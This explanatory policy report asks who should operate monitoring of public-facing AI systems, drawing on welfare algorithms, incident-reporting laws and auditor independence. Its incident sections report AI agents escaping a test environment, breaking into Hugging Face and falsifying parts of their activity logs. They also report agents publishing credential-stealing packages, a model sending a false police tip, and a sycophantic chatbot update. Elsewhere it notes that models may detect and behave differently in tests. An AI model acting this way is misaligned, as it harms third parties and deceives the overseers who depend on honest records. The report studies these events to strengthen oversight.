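# Who Should Operate Monitoring of AI Systems That Affect the Public?

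## What is monitoring of an AI system, and who can operate it?

Monitoring of an AI system is the repeated observation of the system in use and of its effects on people. Public agencies and companies use AI to select benefit claims for fraud checks, screen job applicants, decide on loans and talk with the public, and some of these systems have harmed people for years before anyone stopped them. The Dutch national government used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles of parents who received child care benefits. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that over six years officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and that the government resigned over it in 2021. Early warning is monitoring meant to detect a harm soon enough for someone to limit it. In the Dutch case,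 that would have meant detecting the harm in the first of those six years.

The operator is the body that runs the monitoring. It chooses what to look for, collects the data and issues the warnings. The monitored party is the company or public agency whose AI system the operator watches, and it can be its own operator. The affected population is the people the system acts on, whether or not they use it or know about it. For example, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) counts both patients and healthcare workers as affected by software that writes up doctors' appointments.

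For example, in a hypothetical city, 40,000 people claim benefits. Software gives every claim a risk score once a month, and the 200 claims with the highest scores go to fraud investigators, who can demand bank statements, visit the claimant's home and hold back payments until they close the file. The benefits office is the monitored party. The affected population is the 40,000 claimants and the partners and children who live on the payments. Most of these people have never heard of the score. An update then leads the software to count irregular wages as a sign of undeclared income. Claims from people who work shifts for several employers now reach the top 200 far more often, although most of these claimants have declared every hour.

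Amsterdam did something similar to the invented city in 2023, when it tried out a system called Smart Check on live welfare applications. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, the software used 15 data points to label each application "research-worthy" or "not research-worthy", and an employee then checked the result.

### How monitoring differs from testing, audit and surveillance

Developers commonly evaluate an AI system before they release it, mostly in controlled settings. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why a good result in these tests may not hold after release. Many AI systems can respond differently to the same input. Users do things that testers did not think of. Some models can detect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently outside the test.

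Smart Check is a simpler system than a chatbot, but it also behaved differently in use than in testing. According to Lighthouse Reports, in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the first version was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as applicants with a Western one. The city's engineers changed the weights of cases in the training data, tested again, and found that the gap had nearly vanished. When the city let the model screen every incoming application in a pilot, the bias reversed. The model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than foreigners, and women 22 percent more often than men. It also sent more people to the investigators, who found real problems at about the same rate as before. The city shelved the system that November. The model had fully replaced the caseworkers' own screening during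 the pilot, so the city could not monitor it against human results from the same months.

An audit is harder to tell apart from monitoring, and people use the terms differently. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran the workshops behind the work of Rao and colleagues, where one of the open questions participants raised was "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?" *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses "auditing" for checks that continue throughout a system's life. More usually, an audit is a single examination on a given date, often against a fixed standard. If an auditor examines the invented city's software in January and finds it sound, that audit can't catch an update in March.

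Monitoring an AI system is easily confused with surveillance of individuals, in which an authority watches a particular person. In 1984, for example, a Dutch single mother, Albine Grumböck, learned that a neighbour who worked for the local welfare office had been secretly recording visits from a male friend. The office cut her benefits, and she won them back in court. Monitoring instead examines how often a welfare office and its software make mistakes about claimants. The two activities can draw on the same records, though, so a careless monitor can expose the people it set out to protect.

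In this report, the "effects" of an AI system include the consequences for people, because the aim is to limit harm to them. Rao and colleagues count any kind of measurement after release as monitoring but, to keep their task manageable, consider only the AI system and the components immediately around it. Under that definition, an operator in the invented city would study the scores but not the rent that a shift worker misses while the office holds back her payment.

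### From a harm detected to a harm limited

Monitoring helps someone only if four things happen in order: the operator detects a harm, it discloses the harm to people outside its own team, those people believe the warning, and someone with the power to limit the harm acts.

Disaster managers have long thought in such chains. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), in its definition of *early warning system*, lists knowledge of the risk, detection and forecasting, communication of the warning, and preparedness to respond, and adds that failure in one component could cause the whole system to fail. Engineers tend to neglect the later links. *The social psychology of public response to warnings* (Mileti and Peek, 2000) reviews research on hazards from floods to toxic chemicals. It describes people who hear a warning, understand it, believe it, conclude that it concerns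 them, and only then decide what to do and do it. Whether they believe the warning depends partly on its source, and people differ over whom they find credible. A confusing warning can also lead too many people to act. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, more than ten times as many people left the area as officials had advised to leave, and 83 percent of those who left cited confusing and conflicting information as a reason.

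If each step has a probability, given that the steps before it succeeded, then the chance that a harm leads to action is the product of the four:

chance of success = detected × disclosed × believed × acted on

In a hypothetical example, Operator A detects 90% of harms and discloses 30% of those it detects. Operator B has poorer data and detects only 40%, but discloses 90% of those.

| Invented illustration | Detects | Discloses, of those detected | Harms that reach outsiders |
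|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| Operator B | 40% | 90% | 36% |

If outsiders believe A and B equally often, and officials respond to them equally often, B achieves more even though its detection rate is less than half of A's. But this lead is fragile, because B loses it if A discloses more than 40% of its findings, or if outsiders believe B's warnings less than three-quarters as often as A's. The second could easily happen to a small group of claimants up against a city's statisticians.

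The calculation undervalues A because a company or agency that monitors itself can fix a fault without telling anybody, which still helps later claimants. It doesn't help people the fault has already harmed, because they never learn that they have grounds to complain. The calculation also treats all harms as equally serious and leaves out false alarms, which may make people less likely to believe an operator the next time.

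In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the model behind ChatGPT that made it flatter and agree with users to a dangerous degree, even encouraging some to stop taking their medication. Users detected the fault and disclosed it on Twitter, and the company took the complaints seriously and withdrew the update by April 29, all within about a week. Around the same time, Reddit threads described severe mental health crises in people whose delusions ChatGPT appeared to have fed, some of them over weeks. Those reports brought no comparably quick response. Dai and colleagues suspect that likes and retweets gave a rough count of how many people had encountered the flattery, while the Reddit threads remained individual stories. They also acknowledge the more obvious explanation, that a company can withdraw an update far more easily than it can fix a harm that builds up over long conversations.

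### Four kinds of operator

Who could run the monitoring? The candidates fall into four kinds: the monitored party itself, the state, outside experts, and the affected population.

The monitored party has the best view of the system. It knows when it changed the software, it can quickly gather more data, and it can fix the problems it finds. But as Dai and colleagues point out, it can also accidentally set the scope of the monitoring too narrowly, or choose to ignore the results. Its automated monitors can also miss incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. It is unclear from this figure how many of those people were members of the public, and cloud service failures are very different from wrongful fraud checks.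 Still, the owners of these services had strong commercial reasons to monitor them closely.

The state's advantage as an operator is that it can order organisations to disclose what they know and then combine the information. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, argue that governments should take the lead because the relevant information is spread across different sources. The firms that host AI models know which businesses have adopted them, application makers know what users do with them, and evidence of the effects on people is scattered among surveys, incident reports and statistics. Where the monitored party is itself a public agency, as in the invented city, the operator has to be another part of the state, such as a national inspectorate.

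Outside experts include university researchers, journalists and hired auditors. They also include standing institutions that track AI systems as epidemiologists track disease, which *Algorithms under scrunity*, from HIIG, a German institute for research on the internet and society, calls AI observatories. Outside experts can often pick their own questions, but they cannot compel anyone to answer, and they may soften what they publish if they depend on government or corporate money. The work is slow even when the monitored organization cooperates. Data protection law barred Amsterdam from giving individual records to the journalists at Lighthouse Reports, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. Some results did not fully match when the city reran its analysis.

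The people affected can also organise to monitor a system, through a union, a patients' group or a tenants' association. They live with the consequences and notice them without having to ask for data, but they can't detect some harms on their own. *A review of studies on community based early warning systems* gives the example of a tsunami that starts far out at sea, which no village can track by itself. A small bias spread over thousands of claimants poses much the same problem, because no individual claimant can recognise it from their own experience.

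In the invented city, the fault that singles out shift workers would look different to each of them.

| Operator | What it could see | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| The benefits office's own analysts | Every score before and after the update, and the outcome of every investigation | The rent that claimants missed while payments stopped; why some of them gave up their claims |
| A national inspectorate | Any record it thinks to demand, from this city and from others that use the same software | Faults that arise between inspections; whatever it does not know to ask for |
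| A university team or a newspaper | Published documents, totals that the office agrees to compute, perhaps a copy of the model to try out on made-up claimants | Individual files; updates since the office last replied |
| A claimants' union | Letters, stopped payments, and the fact that the members in trouble all work shifts | The scores; the claimants whom the software left alone, without whom the union cannot turn its cases into a rate |

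The union might well notice first, and the office could confirm the suspicion in an afternoon. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see everything, as do Vadlamani and colleagues. If A reveals 27% of harms and B 36%, as in the earlier figures, and they miss harms independently, both miss 0.73 × 0.64, or about 47%, and together they reveal about 53%. If they overlook the same harms, the second operator adds less, and in the worst case the two together reveal only the 36% that B would reveal alone.

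Operators differ in what they choose to measure as well as in what data they can access. Amsterdam's first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones, so it appeared biased against non-Dutch applicants. But among the applicants it flagged, it was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch, which suggests the opposite bias. The city chose the first measure, reasoning that it captured how the burden of needless investigations fell on different groups. Another operator with the same data could have chosen the second and warned of bias against Dutch applicants.

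### Distance from the monitored party, closeness to those at risk

The four kinds of operator differ in two separate ways. The first is how independent the operator is of the monitored party, which depends on whether it can choose its questions, reach its findings and publish them without the consent of anyone with a stake in the result. The second is how close it is to the people at risk, including what it knows of their lives and whether it is accountable to them. Ranking the four from least to most trustworthy, with the company at one end and its victims at the other, confuses these two differences.

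A monitor that is independent of the organisation running an AI system does not necessarily understand the people the system affects. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* summarises a study of benefit recipients' views on AI in welfare decisions. The study found that people who do not receive benefits systematically overestimate how far recipients trust AI, even when the researchers rewarded them for a realistic estimate. An outsider with no ties to the benefits office may therefore be just as wrong about claimants as the office is.

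A monitor in the invented city could be independent of the office, close to those at risk, both, or neither. A claimants' union that is funded by its members' dues and employs its own statistician is both. A university team with a research grant is only independent if its members have never claimed a benefit or consulted anyone who has. A panel of claimants is only close if the office appoints and pays them and their reports need its approval. A consultancy that works for the office under a confidentiality agreement and never meets a claimant is neither.

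Real bodies are less clear-cut. Amsterdam had a Participation Council of 15 members, including benefit recipients and advocates, and the city presented Smart Check to it in the autumn of 2021. The council was close to those at risk and free enough to object. Its comments led the city to reduce the number of variables and drop age from the model. But the council only advised on the system and did not operate any monitoring of it. The city chose the measures, held the data and decided what to do with the results. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city continued for another year and a half, and stopped when its own pilot produced disappointing figures.

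## Who watches AI systems today, and what do they miss?

The organisation that runs an AI system usually does most of the monitoring itself, as in Amsterdam. The EU and a few American states require companies to report the worst incidents to the authorities. Two public databases also collect reports of incidents, mostly from the news.

### What companies see in their own data

A company that runs a chatbot can search every conversation for signs of trouble. In October 2025, about six months after the Reddit threads about delusions, OpenAI published estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so those were roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

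No outsider could have produced these figures. A newspaper can collect cases, but it can't calculate a rate without knowing how many people were exposed to the system. Privacy is another argument for leaving this work to the company. People who tell a chatbot that they want to die would probably not want an inspector or a research team to read the conversation.

But the company also decides what counts as a sign of psychosis, how often to repeat the count and whether to publish it. Because these conditions are so rare, small measurement errors matter a great deal, as OpenAI acknowledged. If its method wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, that would be 800,000 people, more than the whole estimate for psychosis and mania. Outsiders can't check for such errors without the conversations. The estimate also doesn't show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse, or what happened to people after they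 closed the app.

Companies also overlook things in their own records. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October and complained of the delay. Hoefer also points out that a company might prefer to write little down, because a candid report of what failed and what the engineers knew at the time is as useful to anyone who wants to sue as it is for preventing the next incident.

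### What companies must tell the state

On paper, the EU's AI Act has the broadest reporting duty. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those that public agencies and companies use for benefits, hiring, credit and policing. Article 72 requires the provider, the organisation that supplies the system, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national regulator (the market surveillance authority) in the country where they happened. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* sets out the definition of a serious incident, which covers deaths; serious damage to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A discriminatory fraud check could therefore count.

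These duties will have little effect for some time. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but that year's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act are much narrower. They apply to "frontier" models, the general-purpose models that take the most computing power to train. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that both laws put obligations only on developers, so a bank or a welfare office that uses one of these models has no duty under them to report anything. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets up the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) inside the state's financial regulator. DIGIT can add transparency requirements by regulation,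 while California relied on existing agencies, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The office is still tiny, and *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported its first full-time appointment in September.

| Law | Who must report | What | To whom, and how fast | Can the public file? | Can the public see reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
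| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authority, within 15 days; 10 after a death, 2 for the most widespread cases | Anyone can complain to the same authority that a system breaks the Act | No |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents" | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes | No, only an anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
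| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents" | DIGIT, within 72 hours | Yes | DIGIT is to issue yearly reports |

The public has only a weak right to report AI incidents. Anyone can file a report through the portal on the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page of Cal OES, California's emergency office. But under the text of SB 53, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, the office must review developers' reports and "may" review reports from the public. The form also requires the reasons the incident qualifies as critical, which few people outside an AI company could give. New York asks for the same information, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* adds that New York's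 law gives people who have suffered harm no right to sue under it.

The deadlines are also less strict than they look. California's 15 days run from the day the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours run from when the developer concludes that a critical incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe one has, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A company that searches its records less carefully therefore has less to report. If these laws had covered the false police tip, Anthropic's reporting period would have started in late September, and the two months in which nobody noticed the tip would not have broken either deadline.

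In October 2026, the White House demanded that AI developers disclose incidents immediately. The guidance that three federal agencies then published is voluntary. According to Hoefer, it covers AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that overstep their controls during training and testing, and the agencies also ask companies to share near misses.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models and datasets. The first warning came from Hugging Face, which detected the breach and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said that the agents were its own (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026).

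California's reporting law played no part in this. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's emergency office, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this causes death or bodily injury;
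- the developer loses control of a model, with the same result;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The breach injured nobody and cost far less than a billion dollars, so deception is the only remaining ground for requiring a report. Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena thought each part of the deception test was debatable. Published information did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and the increase in catastrophic risk seemed hardest to establish. In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that some agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. That makes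 deception much easier to argue, but Snow had given his answer more than two weeks earlier. Arnold and Llerena had already pointed out that a developer has to settle these questions before it owes a report, even though the report is meant to help settle them.

Even with a report, the state would have learned little. SB 53 requires the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether the developer was using the model internally. New York's 72-hour deadline wouldn't have helped either, because New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident as California does.

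OpenAI did report the breach to the EU's regulators. Providers of the most powerful models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, but LawAI argues that the regulators heard about this one partly by luck. The breach fits the legal definition only as "serious harm to property", which seems to mean physical property. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they aren't binding. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report that incident, and LawAI suspects that the unclear rule is at least part of the reason.

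Most of what outsiders know about the breach comes from OpenAI and the investigators it let in. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, though OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report can therefore help other developers understand how agents behave, but the public can't learn from it whether OpenAI ignored an early warning. California's attorney general has since announced his own investigation.

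### Two diagnoses

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, treats the breach as typical. The public learned of the year's incidents from independent researchers, AI firms, the companies their agents had broken into, and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements, but these did not bring the incidents to light. The brief recommends that governments extend the requirements to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, and require independent investigations of serious incidents. It also proposes a trial of "safe harbor" rules to protect companies that report early and candidly. These rules would reduce the legal risk that Hoefer describes, but could also disadvantage people with a claim against the company, depending on how far the protection goes.

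Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, think New York's law covers the wrong systems. The law identifies frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang would look instead at how autonomously a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can operate. A small model with access to a hospital's prescriptions may be more dangerous than a large one that only answers questions. They also point to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers never see what users do with these models, so a reporting duty on developers alone would leave out the resulting incidents. They want the duty to extend to the other firms in the chain between developer and user.

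The Hugging Face case supports their objection to compute thresholds. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and according to LawAI, the public record doesn't show whether the unreleased model mainly responsible for the breach exceeded that threshold. If it didn't, OpenAI had no duty to report on that model, whatever the model did. LawAI proposes attaching the duty to the developer instead, so that a company with one frontier model must report on all its models. That would be simple to apply, but it would still leave out small firms and everyone who runs an open model.

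There is still a good argument for the threshold, because a company knows how much computing power it used and a fixed number spares small firms the paperwork. Assessing autonomy and context requires judgement, and SB 53's deception category has already shown how easily a reporting duty fails when the company must first make a difficult judgement. To be workable, Matias and Zhang's proposal would need criteria that a business can check in a few minutes, such as whether the system can send messages, spend money or change records without a person's approval.

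California may soon change its law. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for wider incident reporting, mandatory independent oversight and a power to order emergency shutdowns. On 1 December, Newsom said he would issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could prepare. But Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that the bills are only drafts, and that their fate will probably depend on the next governor, Xavier Becerra.

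### Databases built from the news

The public can read about AI incidents in two main collections. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and its staff also search news and fact-checking sites around the world. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to find incidents in news coverage. Their counts are hard to compare, partly because people do not agree on what an incident is. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025.

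Both collections include only harms that somebody has made public. *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) examines how this affects coverage of Africa. Between February 2020 and July 2026, African countries accounted for about 1.3% of incidents in the OECD's monitor and 4.2% in the AI Incident Database. The continent has more than 1.5 billion people, nearly a fifth of the world's population.

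These percentages don't measure how many African incidents are missing. If Africans encounter fewer AI systems than Europeans or Americans do, their share of incidents would be low even with perfect reporting, and neither database records how many systems people in each region encounter. The types of incident on record are better evidence of underreporting. Most of the African cases are deepfakes, scams and fraud, which Iradukunda attributes to the ease of discovering them. A deepfake is public as soon as someone posts it, but when a bank wrongly turns down a loan, it tells only the applicant, who may not know that software was involved, and no journalist hears of it. The same bias must affect the databases' coverage everywhere, but it will be worse where fewer reporters and researchers are looking for incidents.

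Iradukunda argues that this harms other regions too. AI models tend to be less safe in languages for which developers have little training data, many of them African, and the same models are sold worldwide. If anyone recorded the failures that appear first in those languages, people elsewhere could use the records as a warning.

### Regulators without a coordinator

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the result of a parliamentary inquiry, found that many British regulators deal with some harms from AI but no single body coordinates them, so some people will suffer harm and get no redress. Witnesses gave the committee examples very different from the catastrophes in SB 53. They include software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for disciplinary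 action without reasonable cause.

The communications regulator, Ofcom, can deal with AI only within the sectors Parliament has given it. The data protection and equality regulators cover the whole economy, but only for breaches of the laws they enforce. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) records testimony on the resulting gaps from a witness from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. He said that no regulator was responsible for AI in recruitment and employment, or in much of the public sector, including benefits.

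The committee wants an AI Bill and a new AI regulator. The existing regulators told the committee they would prefer a body to coordinate their work, Computer Weekly reported. Coordination would help when a case falls between two regulators' remits, but it would do little for a benefit claimant whose case no regulator covers. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says that the government's deadline for replying to the report has passed without any commitments.

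### The people left out

In the invented city, the benefits office holds back a shift worker's payment after the software update. If she lived in California, she could fill in the state's form, but it is for critical safety incidents involving frontier models. A late payment is not such an incident, and her fraud score does not come from a frontier model. In Britain, she could complain about her fraud score to the data protection regulator, but only if she knew the score existed.

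EU law would help her most, but only from December 2027, when the office would have to tell her that it uses the software and the provider would have to report a breach of fundamental rights. Working irregular hours is not in itself a protected characteristic like sex or ethnic origin, so the provider would see nothing to report unless it noticed that shift workers in this city are mostly, say, women or migrants. The incident databases would record her case if a newspaper wrote about it, but a newspaper is unlikely to cover one late payment.

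Nobody has a clear duty to look for harms like hers, which are small for each person, spread over thousands of people, and caused by ordinary software. People harmed by an open model on a stranger's computer are no better off, since no company sees how it is used and no law requires the stranger to report it. Operators also miss people because of how they define their counts. OpenAI's estimate of mental distress covers ChatGPT users, so it leaves out the parents and partners who live with a user experiencing psychosis.

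## What makes a monitor independent of the company or agency it watches?

Suppose the benefits office in the invented city responds to complaints from shift workers by hiring a consultancy to check its fraud software every year. The consultancy has its own staff and offices, so the city can truthfully call the checks external. Whether they are also independent depends on the contract. An outsider who wants to know should ask about five things:

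- selection: who chose the consultancy;
- payment: who pays it, and whether the amount depends on what it finds;
- scope: who decides which questions it examines and which records it sees;
- publication: who can delay, edit or stop its report;
- termination: who can end the arrangement, and for what reasons.

If a monitor lacks one safeguard, the others may not be enough. If the office lets the consultancy publish whatever it likes but gives it only data from before the March update, the report will be honest but useless for judging the updated system. If the consultancy sees everything but needs the office to renew its contract each year, its staff may have the renewal in mind when they word their findings.

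### Why an auditor might keep quiet

Financial auditors have had this problem for much longer, since companies usually choose and pay the firms that check their accounts. Linda DeAngelo's *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981) defined the quality of an audit as the market's estimate of the probability that the auditor will both find a breach in a client's accounts and report it. Detection and disclosure are the first two steps from a harm to a remedy. Detection depends mostly on skill and disclosure on independence, though an auditor who doesn't want to know about a problem can also avoid looking for it.

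A simple calculation shows the incentive. An auditor that cares only about money stays silent about a breach when

future fees × chance of losing the client by reporting > penalty for silence × chance that someone discovers the silence

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the consultancy expects $200,000 in future fees from the benefits office and has a 50% chance of losing them if it reports the fault. Reporting then costs it $100,000 on average. If it says nothing, it has a 5% chance of losing $1 million in fines and business, which costs it $50,000 on average. To make reporting the cheaper choice, the city would have to more than double either the penalty or the chance of discovery, or cut the chance of losing the fees for reporting from 50% to below 25%.

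DeAngelo argued that large auditors are more trustworthy because they have more to lose. If discovery would also cost the consultancy $2 million of business with other cities, the expected cost of silence rises to $150,000, and reporting becomes cheaper. But Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when it approved Enron's misleading accounts, and the scandal destroyed the firm in 2002. The firm had strong reason to be careful, but the partners who handled Enron may have cared more about keeping it as a client.

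If a regulator assigns auditors at random, the benefits office can't reward silence with another contract, so the consultancy loses no money by reporting the fault. Silence still costs it $50,000 on average. That expected loss is essential because, if nobody checked the auditors, the consultancy would have no financial reason either to lie or to do the work properly.

A monitor that takes no money from a company can still have a reason to soften its findings. A research group that studies unreleased AI models needs the company's permission to see them, so it could lose future access if it writes an unflattering report, just as a paid monitor could lose future fees.

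### What happened when Gujarat changed the rules

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires many polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant used to choose its own auditor and pay for the work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test new auditing rules for two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new rules, while the rest continued as before.

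Under the new rules, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a flat fee high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit. Other engineers then repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). Independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which poor equipment can't easily explain. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

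The plants' emissions also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations across all pollutants, a unit based on how widely plants differ from one another. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The regulator tended to reserve its heaviest penalties for extreme violations, so an honest report was riskiest for these plants.

This is unusually good evidence, because the researchers chose at random which plants got the new rules and measured the true values separately. But they introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, and a government that copied only the random assignment of auditors could not count on the same results. Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally removed their reason to please the plants. The repeat measurements raised the chance of discovery, and the bonus rewarded accuracy. The flat fee may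 also have mattered by itself, because an auditor who is paid less than a real measurement costs is tempted to make one up.

Checks on an AI system would also be harder to repeat. Two engineers can measure the same chimney and compare numbers, but AI evaluators often use different methods. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, said in October that this makes their results hard to compare and that reproducing a test may require access to the model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The choice of measure can also determine the result, as it did in Amsterdam. Random assignment would stop a city from shopping for an auditor who prefers the convenient measure, but the auditor would still have to work out which measure is right.

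### Audits that AI users pay for themselves

Under New York City's Local Law 144, as under the old system in Gujarat, companies choose and pay their own auditors. Since July 2023, employers that use software to score or screen job candidates have needed an independent audit of it for racial and sex bias, done within the past year. They must also post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the software. Either the employer or the software's vendor picks and pays the auditor, but the city's rules exclude auditors who helped to build or use the software, or who have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

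Employers have an even simpler way to avoid bad publicity, because they decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. It covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Outsiders can't tell whether each of the other employers broke the law, doesn't use such software, or decided that its software isn't covered. An employer whose audit turns out badly also has a good reason to decide that its software isn't covered, so the published audits may give too favourable a picture.

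The city did little to find out. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, found that the responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city's hotline also misdirected three-quarters of the staff's test calls. The chance of discovery in the inequality was close to zero, so even strict rules on who may audit could not achieve much.

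The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The audit covers their duties under the Act, including how they assess and reduce the risks of their recommendation algorithms. To keep auditors independent, the Act bars audit fees that depend on the result. A firm may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and it may not sell the platform other services on the matters under audit for a year before or after the audit.

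Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms choose their own auditors and can remove confidential information before they publish the audit report. But they must send the complete version to the European Commission and a national regulator, and explain what they removed. Several of the first reports, which came out in late 2024, included negative findings, so auditors do sometimes criticise the companies that pay them. The Commission can read the full report and run its own investigation of the platform, which probably gives auditors more reason to worry about leaving something out.

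### Evaluators inside AI companies

In a newer arrangement, embedded evaluators work for an outside organisation but sit in an AI company's offices to assess its systems and practices. In September 2026, two months after the breach of Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of such evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in full in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

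These pledges went well beyond the usual terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its earlier contracts with outside testers. The testers had to submit their publications to OpenAI for written approval, and one excerpt lists the agreement's own terms as confidential. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the nonprofit evaluator METR wrote private reports for the companies, which then approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

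On 18 September, more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter on what a credible arrangement would need. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

1. The evaluators are independent. No AI company owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or pays them according to what they find.
2. A company takes in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other and with its staff.
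3. The evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company may redact only for a few purposes, such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and only for a limited time.
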